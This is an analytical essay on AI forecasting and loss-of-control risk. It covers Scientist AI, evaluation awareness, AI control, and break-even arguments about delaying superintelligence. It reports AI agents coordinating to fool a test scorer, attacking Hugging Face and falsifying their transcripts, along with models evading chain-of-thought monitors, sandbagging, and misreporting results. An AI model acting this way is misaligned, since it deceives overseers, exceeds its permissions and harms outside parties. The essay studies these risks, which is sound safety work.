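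In January 2025, he predicted that something better would replace the language-model approach as the core of AI systems within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. His company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, less than a hundredth of what Meta plans to spend on AI infrastructure this year. Even if he is right about the method, he may not have enough money to develop it first.

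### Byrnes on brain-like AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a more abrupt replacement. Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as 100 million similar units running more or less one learning method. The instructions for building the brain fit into our rather small genome, and people with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah later invented farming, computers and rockets.

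Language models, by contrast, get most of their power from imitating human text. In his view, this makes them useful quickly but gives them no clear way to go beyond what people already know. Children can do more than imitate. They create a grammatical language when they grow up without one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. Nobody would expect a language model trained on text without grammar to do the same.

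Byrnes guesses that someone could train a human-level system of this kind on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 operations is about 2 × 10^22, which ten Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could do in a little over three weeks. He bases this guess on his opinions about how much calculation the brain does, which nobody has been able to check by building such a system.

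One of his claims that is easier to test is that language models would never be able to found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Nobody has reported that one has. But he also expected them to remain research tools like a search engine, and that looks much less likely after 2026. He had used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to show that a problem can go unsolved for decades and still have a simple answer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026), Claude and Levent Alpoge have now proved it. The first proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

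If that holds up, calling Claude a search engine is no longer reasonable. The result still doesn't show that a language model could discover the learning method Byrnes has in mind, because no program can check a theory of the cortex line by line.

### The AAAI survey

Many others share these three men's view. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

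This figure cannot prove that scaling has failed, though people often cite it as proof. The question was about AGI, not superintelligence, and its wording leaves it unclear which improvements would still count as a current approach. A respondent who considered long reasoning and large-scale reinforcement learning new could have answered "unlikely" and been unsurprised by the state of AI in 2026. Academics also have less access to frontier models than the people who train them, though they have less of a financial stake in the answer.

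About 70% of respondents also opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems, another sign that people can doubt scaling without wanting a slowdown.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Sutskever shares some of Bengio's worry about agents. He told Patel that one answer to the danger might be to avoid building "an RL agent in the usual sense", and that it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio and his colleagues released in February 2025, describes a design that starts from this thought.

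Their Scientist AI has two parts. The first is a world model that proposes many possible explanations of the data and gives each a probability, favouring those that are simple and fit the evidence. It treats a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it, which is different from evidence that it's true. The second part answers questions by averaging over the explanations:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer if the theory is true)

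Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI agent's next action will cause serious harm, and there are two theories of how the company's computers work. (The numbers here are invented.) The first theory has a 60% probability of being correct and gives a 0.1% risk of harm. The second has a 40% probability and gives a 5% risk. The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 2.1%. If the company blocks any action with a risk above 1%, it will block this one. A system that used only the more probable theory would have allowed it.

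#### What it means to have no goals

Here, an AI system has a goal when it chooses its outputs for the effect they will have on the world. A good weather forecast has no goal in this sense, because it predicts rain based on the air pressure, not to make people carry umbrellas. Developers train ordinary chatbots partly on whether people like the answers, which can teach a chatbot to say what pleases them. Developers train agents on whether they complete tasks, which can teach an agent to pursue goals.

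Bengio and his colleagues would train Scientist AI only to make its probabilities match the evidence. It would have no lasting memory of its own between questions and no direct way to act. It would also answer as if nobody would see the answer. Otherwise, a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them, such as a forecast of a bank run.

They propose three uses for it. Researchers could ask it to explain results and suggest experiments, companies could use it as a guardrail that checks what agents are about to do, and people could eventually ask it whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible.

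### Tool AI and humanist superintelligence

Tool AI is an older idea. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that an advanced AI could work like an online map, which calculates the best routes and shows them to the driver but doesn't drive the car. This approach restricts how people use a system but largely leaves open how the system comes to prefer one route over another. A developer could train a map to favour roads that pass its advertisers, for example. Scientist AI is a kind of tool, but its designers also want to control what the training rewards, so that no hidden preference lies behind the answer.

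Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has a looser proposal, which he calls "humanist superintelligence". In a November 2025 essay, he described very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and concentrates on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. His systems could have goals and act on them, as long as people set the goals and the limits. The proposal therefore depends on solving the control problem that Bengio hopes to avoid. Limiting a system to medicine should help, but one that can run its own experiments and order its own supplies is still an agent.

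LeCun's design is further from Bengio's than either of these, although both men talk about world models. LeCun's system uses its model to plan how to reach a goal, and every plan must also meet a set of safety rules. If the rule writers leave something out, the planner isn't required to account for it.

### Objections to AI without goals

Companies mostly want work done, and a system that only answers questions leaves that work to someone else. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would also become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which experiments to run and what to learn from. Bengio's guardrail partly answers these objections, because a company that uses it can keep its agents. But dangerous agents would still exist, and the guardrail would have to be at least as intelligent as they are to detect what they are doing.

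The guardrail's limit also has to be very strict. An agent that takes 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of serious harm, would pass a 1% limit at every step but would almost certainly cause serious harm. Checking whole plans would be better than checking steps, but it is much harder because the agent may not know its later steps yet.

Turning Scientist AI into an agent would also be easy. Someone would only need a short program that repeatedly asks it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carries out the answer and reports what happened. Bengio and his colleagues accept this, and say that laws and restrictions on access would have to stop people from doing it. That doesn't seem very reassuring, because the design itself would do nothing to stop a person with terrible goals. An agent built this way would at least pursue the goal somebody gave it, instead of one that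 nobody intended.

A more basic doubt is whether a very good predictor can be free of goals. Working out a hard answer involves deciding what to think about next, which is a kind of planning. Bengio and his colleagues argue that, with enough compute, a model trained their way would approach the correct probabilities and so could not have a hidden agenda. Real networks only approximate this ideal, and testing how close they get would be expensive. LawZero started with about $30 million in donations, less than half of what it cost to train GPT-4.

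### How soon a new method could arrive

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that needing a new method for AGI does not mean there is plenty of time. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. In a simple version, if a method has gone t years without an equally important successor, the chance that it goes another s years without one is t/(t + s). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a one-in-four chance within about five years. People who expect language models to be enough for AGI often predict it no earlier than these dates.

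The figures depend on which breakthrough you count from. Counting from the reasoning models of 2024 would give a one-in-four chance of another within eight months. The next big advance also might not be the one AGI needs. The law is still good enough for Alexander's purpose, because anyone who says a new method is decades away needs a reason beyond the fact that we don't have it yet.

He also doubts that a stall would cause a long delay. About five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few confused months while companies try the ideas they already have, and then progress would resume. On this view, the best forecast is to extend the present trend, whether or not language models turn out to be enough.

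Byrnes has nearly the opposite worry. He agrees that a new method is no reason to relax, and he puts superintelligence "probably" 5 to 25 years away, but he expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly above the trend. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research would be enough to make it superintelligent. He reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress. He expects the change to take at most two years, and doesn't rule out a single training run that starts with an unimpressive system and produces superintelligence within about a week. The system might not be sold before it becomes superintelligent, since its makers would need little money and could spend their time improving it instead.

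A long comment under the post gives strong reasons to expect slower progress. Early versions of a new method would be inefficient, so they would first produce results on enormous clusters, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation or existing language models, which would make it useful earlier and give everyone more warning. Language models also have a simple core, which the commenter thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, yet they took years of work. Even chess and Go programs took many years to go from competent to unbeatable.

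I think the commenter's version is more likely if the new method can borrow from the old one, and Byrnes gives no strong reason why it couldn't.

The two forecasts call for different precautions. Governments can watch the data centres if progress resumes on large clusters. But if Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and knowing where the big data centres are would help only slightly.

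Byrnes is also uneasy about campaigns against language models, because researchers working on a replacement can tell the campaigners that they dislike language models too. These researchers already describe their work with reassuring words such as "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks most of them are sincere, but that their work is the most dangerous in the field.

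## The argument that technical progress alone loses control

Steven Byrnes expects the danger to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. Other critics think the present kind is dangerous enough. They argue that if companies keep making AI more capable and leave safety to catch up, people will lose control of it. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems become more capable faster than people get better at checking what those systems are aiming at.
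2. Safety tests lose their value once a system can recognise them.
3. When AI helps build AI, people have less time to notice a fault before the next system inherits it.
4. Past some level of capability, people cannot undo a mistake.

Developers can lose control of a system that pursues something they did not intend and is good at getting it, even if the system is not conscious or hostile.

### Two forms of the argument

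Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the strong form of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think disaster is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. Developers train a network by rewarding its behaviour rather than writing its goals, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sweet things because sugar is a source of energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners that provide almost none. A superintelligence might likewise want things that only resembled what its developers had rewarded. Almost any goal would be easier to achieve with more resources and nobody able to switch it off, so it would have reason to compete with people for control, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect people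 to lose.

In the moderate form of the argument, the risk depends on how much care developers take and how much time they have. Dario Amodei is its best-known defender. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. He thinks this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. But he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. In the strong form, an extra year achieves little unless somebody uses it to find a different method.

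The weakest step in the strong form of the argument is from goals that nobody can predict to goals that would kill everyone. Unlike evolution, which could not look inside a brain or retrain an adult, developers can examine a network and adjust it thousands of times. Models also learn from human writing, so they start with human concepts of kindness and harm, which may make the intended goals easier to reach. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can know what people value without valuing it. That is true, but it shows only that disaster is possible, not that it is the most likely outcome. The likelihood depends largely on whether developers could tell that the training had gone wrong.

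### Better behaviour, worse visibility

By their developers' own measures, recent models behave better than older ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

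Risk can rise even when failures become rarer. If a new model fails half as often, but people trust it with work in which each failure does three times the damage, the expected harm rises by half. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz describes such a model, which could be both Anthropic's best aligned so far and the one whose failures were most dangerous. He later argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving, but more slowly than capabilities, and that the lack of a disaster is only modest evidence of safety. If the risk of disaster were 5% a year, there would still be an 86% chance of going three years without one.

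OpenAI's evidence on checking, which is what the premise is about, is less comforting. Developers use other models to search a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out, for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in innocent-looking text, so the evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

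These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed, and are weak evidence that it would do the same unprompted. OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than Sol. But a monitor is most useful when alignment training has failed unnoticed, and then good average behaviour would not make up for a monitor that can miss sabotage.

Astra also uses a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times, so more of the computation can happen inside the network before it writes a word. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He wanted an industry standard for keeping chains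 of thought readable. Without one, a company that keeps them readable may lose customers to a competitor with cheaper, more opaque models.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did several of the things that developers use monitors to catch. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

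On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and some of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but these agents found traces of others in a system they shared and turned that system into a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it.

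The agents on the board organised large projects to fool the program that scored the test. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents risked their own success by running experiments to get information for the others. On July 11, the projects grew into an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

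The agents could probably have cheated without any of this. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task. They did not rely on this method because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents nevertheless researched extensively how to falsify or delete their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. This weakens the case for solving the problem by adding monitors, because these agents tampered with the evidence a monitor would have used merely because they expected one.

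The circumstances were unusual because the agents were doing hacking tasks, many of which were impossible, and one of the models was an internal one that OpenAI called "highly persistent". The incident is therefore fairly weak evidence of what an ordinary assistant would do with somebody's email. It is much stronger evidence that agents can organise on a large scale when their developer has tried to keep them apart, and that they can do so for a goal as mundane as passing a test.

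It's still unclear why training produced agents like these. To find out, METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. The researchers could also retrain a model without parts of the data to see what changes.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though the investigators say they note any omission important to their conclusions. They also knew that harsh findings might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They had far too much material to read, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any.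 Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks future investigators probably will.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is in a test evaluation awareness. A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model passes their test 95% of the time, and a misaligned one 20% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

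(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.3%.

Now suppose a misaligned model would recognise half of such tests, and would pass those as often as a safe model would. After a pass, there is a 6.3% chance that the model is misaligned. If a misaligned model would recognise every test, the chance after a pass is 10%, the same as before the test.

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness with an automated investigator that looks at a model's internal activity as well as its words. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have shaped a real choice. According to the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in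 November. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot use the 43% to judge how far to discount the good audit scores.

A small outside experiment suggests that newer models change their behaviour more when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how models handled a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%.

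This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The extra sentence might also have hinted that honesty mattered more than the result. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first the author thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, but a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code, which made cheating look like honest work.

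An audit can still be useful if the model recognises some of the tests. If a model behaved badly whenever it thought a situation was real, and recognised 43% of several thousand scenarios as tests, its bad behaviour would show in the rest. But the tests it recognises could be the ones that matter most, because a convincing chance to take over a data centre is much harder for a developer to fake than an ordinary coding task.

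#### Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic has published the most careful case that the present risk is small. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later on September 22, also rated the risk "low". The company kept that rating for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with it.

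Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the reasoning claim by claim. One claim is that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. If a model did have such a fault, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other protections would prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends heavily on the fault being absent, and part of the evidence for that comes from tests that models increasingly recognise as tests.

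Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand its monitoring better, than researchers believe. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these objections to its own argument. But it made both the models and the tests and chose the rating, and outsiders have to trust it on most of the details.

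### AI that builds and checks AI

AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, though the company sees no sustained doubling of its pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. If METR is right, by the time the company discovered a fault that took six months to notice, it would have done more than eleven months' worth of research at the old pace. It might already have used the faulty model to train, grade and test its successor.

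But AI can also speed up the search for faults. The best evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers mostly connected with Anthropic. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model and checked its score. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or to train on test questions.

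For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had not seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas about seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

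A smaller experiment is closer to the situation in the loss-of-control argument, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with training data it created. The improved model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, and its training used only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

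All of this requires a test that shows whether the fix worked. Agents have no measure of success when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only after days of independent work, which would make each experiment slow. Although their own findings on alignment are unusually encouraging, they worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. This is the first premise of the loss-of-control argument.

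The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the model that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 caught, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

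### Mistakes that people cannot undo

A company that finds a serious fault in a model can now withdraw it and train it again. It would lose that option if copies were running on computers it didn't control, or if the model could outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to shut it down. There is almost certainly a level of capability at which this could happen. People disagree about how close AI is to that level and whether anyone will notice before it gets there.

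The Hugging Face attack was well below that level. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but he shows no calculation behind this. Cotra went further on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, she wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". It's unclear what that percentage means, but she had spent days with the transcripts, which few other outsiders have done.

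Yudkowsky and Soares make irreversibility central to the strong form of the argument. They argue that developers can practise only on systems too weak to escape correction, and that the method then has to work the first time on a system strong enough to escape it. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach after launch. The usual reply, which a commenter under Tegmark's post also gave, is that developers should be able to learn a lot from models just short of the dangerous level.

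That reply works if the weaker and stronger models behave alike. It fails if a model behaves well only when it has no chance of misbehaving successfully, because the weaker model would then pass every test and the stronger one would not. This would be another case of evaluation awareness, except that the model would be right that its earlier opportunities weren't real.

### Normal technology and careful choices

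Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a more capable system does not automatically become more powerful. People decide what AI may do, they write, and organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A company would not let an AI system run something critical before the system had proved reliable at less important work. They add that people can control a system without knowing its goals, for example by limiting its permissions, keeping logs, auditing its work and building in automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and would rather make society resilient to accidents in general.

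Much of the Hugging Face incident fits their account. The system that the agents used as a message board was not designed to keep its users apart, and ordinary security work would probably have prevented the incident. But nobody decided to give the agents access to Hugging Face. They got it themselves during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption protects hospitals and power stations from unreliable AI much better than it protects them from agents that break out of a laboratory. AI companies are also the first to use their own systems, and they have adopted them quickly.

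A related view is that engineers find faults through use and then fix them, as they did with aircraft. There is some evidence for this too, as Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests. The approach works when a fault is visible, people survive it, and the repair removes it. If peralice's result holds up, the repair in Fable 5.2 may have partly taught the model when to behave.

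In November, Amodei (2026) answered in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He objected to people who treat AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. With the right choices, he wrote, people can make the risks "very small". If he ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, Anthropic would stop.

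Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that care is enough. He also thinks Amodei has to believe it, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry and setting an example, which also speeds up the race. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

Even if Amodei needs the belief, he could be right. He claims that better choices reduce the risk, and also that good choices can make it very small while companies go on to build superintelligence. The first claim is hard to deny, and even Yudkowsky and Soares accept it, since they want people to choose not to build superintelligence. The second needs evidence about systems more capable than any that exist. Amodei has good evidence that care helps with present models, but according to the argument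 about irreversible mistakes, that evidence may not carry over to more capable ones.

### Whether alignment and control are different problems

In November 2026, OpenAI said there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, for a reason that none of the four premises covers. It argued that even if a system were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

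This argument seems contradictory, because if developers and users intend to keep the ability to stop a perfectly aligned system, it will stop when they ask.

OpenAI's claim makes sense if control means more than an off switch. Suppose an aligned system runs a country's electricity grid and proposes a redesign that no engineer can understand. The government can refuse, but it can't tell whether refusing is wise. After several years in which every proposal has worked, it will probably stop refusing. The system would then be making the decisions, even though it has deceived no one and the government can still switch it off.

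Alignment also doesn't guarantee control when people want different things, because a system perfectly aligned with one company gives everybody else no control. And if developers aligned a system with people's welfare instead of their instructions, it might resist a shutdown that it correctly expected to do harm.

People can also have control without alignment. In 2023, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research began studying how to get useful work from a model that might be working against them. In one of their methods, a weaker but trusted model checks the stronger one's work and sends the most suspicious parts to a person. This doesn't require knowing the stronger model's goals, but it has the same limit as Bengio's guardrail, because a checker that falls too far behind the stronger model will miss bad work.

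Alignment and control are different problems, though solving either makes the other less urgent. Control protects people while they can't confirm that a system is aligned. As control weakens, people depend more on the system being aligned, and on having confirmed this beforehand.

OpenAI wants the criteria for going beyond a first capability threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Such criteria would help against a system that hides what it is doing. They would help much less in the electricity grid example, where the engineers could read every step of the system's reasoning and still not know whether to approve the plan.

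## What a delay costs and what it buys

Dario Amodei wants to slow AI down, but he also makes one of the better arguments for speed. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people who would otherwise have lived will die in each year of delay.

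A delay would also postpone gains in wealth and security. If advanced AI raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, a one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer at every later date than they would have been. Superintelligence might help people counter new bioweapons or avoid wars, so a delay would leave them exposed to those dangers for longer. Most of the careful arguments for speed are about deaths, which are easier to count than these losses.

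Marc Andreessen gives the bluntest version of the argument against delay, claiming that slowing AI is a form of murder. In the passage TechRadar quoted, the preventable deaths he refers to include those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives AI could end.

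The number of lives lost to a slowdown depends on which AI development it delays. A limit on the largest training runs wouldn't delay self-driving cars, because they don't need superintelligence. A broad pause would lead to more deaths, since general models increasingly help with medical research too.

### A break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would let 0.75% of people die. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would save as many lives on average as it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%.

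| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that makes up for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would prevent all deaths | 0.75 points |
| It would prevent a tenth of them | 0.075 points |
| It would prevent all of them, and the next 1,000 years of births also count | about 0.04 points |

The last row includes a thousand years of future births, assuming about 130 million a year, which raises the number of lives lost to extinction from 8 billion to 138 billion. Someone who counts a million years of future births would accept a year's delay for a reduction in extinction risk of less than one in a million.

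The calculation also treats a prevented death as equal to a death from extinction. That is fair if superintelligence cures ageing. If it only gave each dying person another ten years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even point in the first row would fall to about 0.2 points.

People who think the risk is tiny can consistently oppose any delay. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, no amount of safety work can lower it by 0.75 points. For someone who puts the chance at 40%, a year's delay would be justified if the safety work done in that time removed a fiftieth of the risk, or 0.8 points.

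### Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the dangers of superintelligence famous with a 2014 book. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he now argues that people should often accept a high risk to get it. He compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without the operation, whereas others have compared it to Russian roulette.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with extinction risk x increases life expectancy when

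(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Each year, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, but people keep dying. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is how quickly the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. The table gives some of his results.

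| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk starts high and safety research lowers it at a moderate speed. If the research works very well, it soon removes most of the risk and there is little reason to keep waiting, and if it barely works, waiting achieves little.

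These results depend heavily on the 2.5% death rate, which is much too high for the next few years. It would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom gets it by assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying every year, but most people alive today are unlikely to die soon. With the real rate of 0.75%, the threshold falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but 8 months is much less accurate.

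The correction matters less in his more detailed models. One of them discounts the future by 3% a year and assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best choice in that model is to launch at once, but with the real death rate it would be to wait a little over two years.

#### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it as an assistant. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% or 10% for five years after that. The first 16 months of research after AGI would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%, while five years of research before AGI, at 5% a year, would cut it only to 15.5%. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years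 before fully deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumed rates, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that researchers can study a system safely before they deploy it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a system can already do harm before it is deployed. A more capable one might make the pause dangerous.

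Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, leaves future generations to later work, and does not claim to have settled what governments should do. He notes that his 2003 paper showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for the sake of future people if it made extinction less likely.

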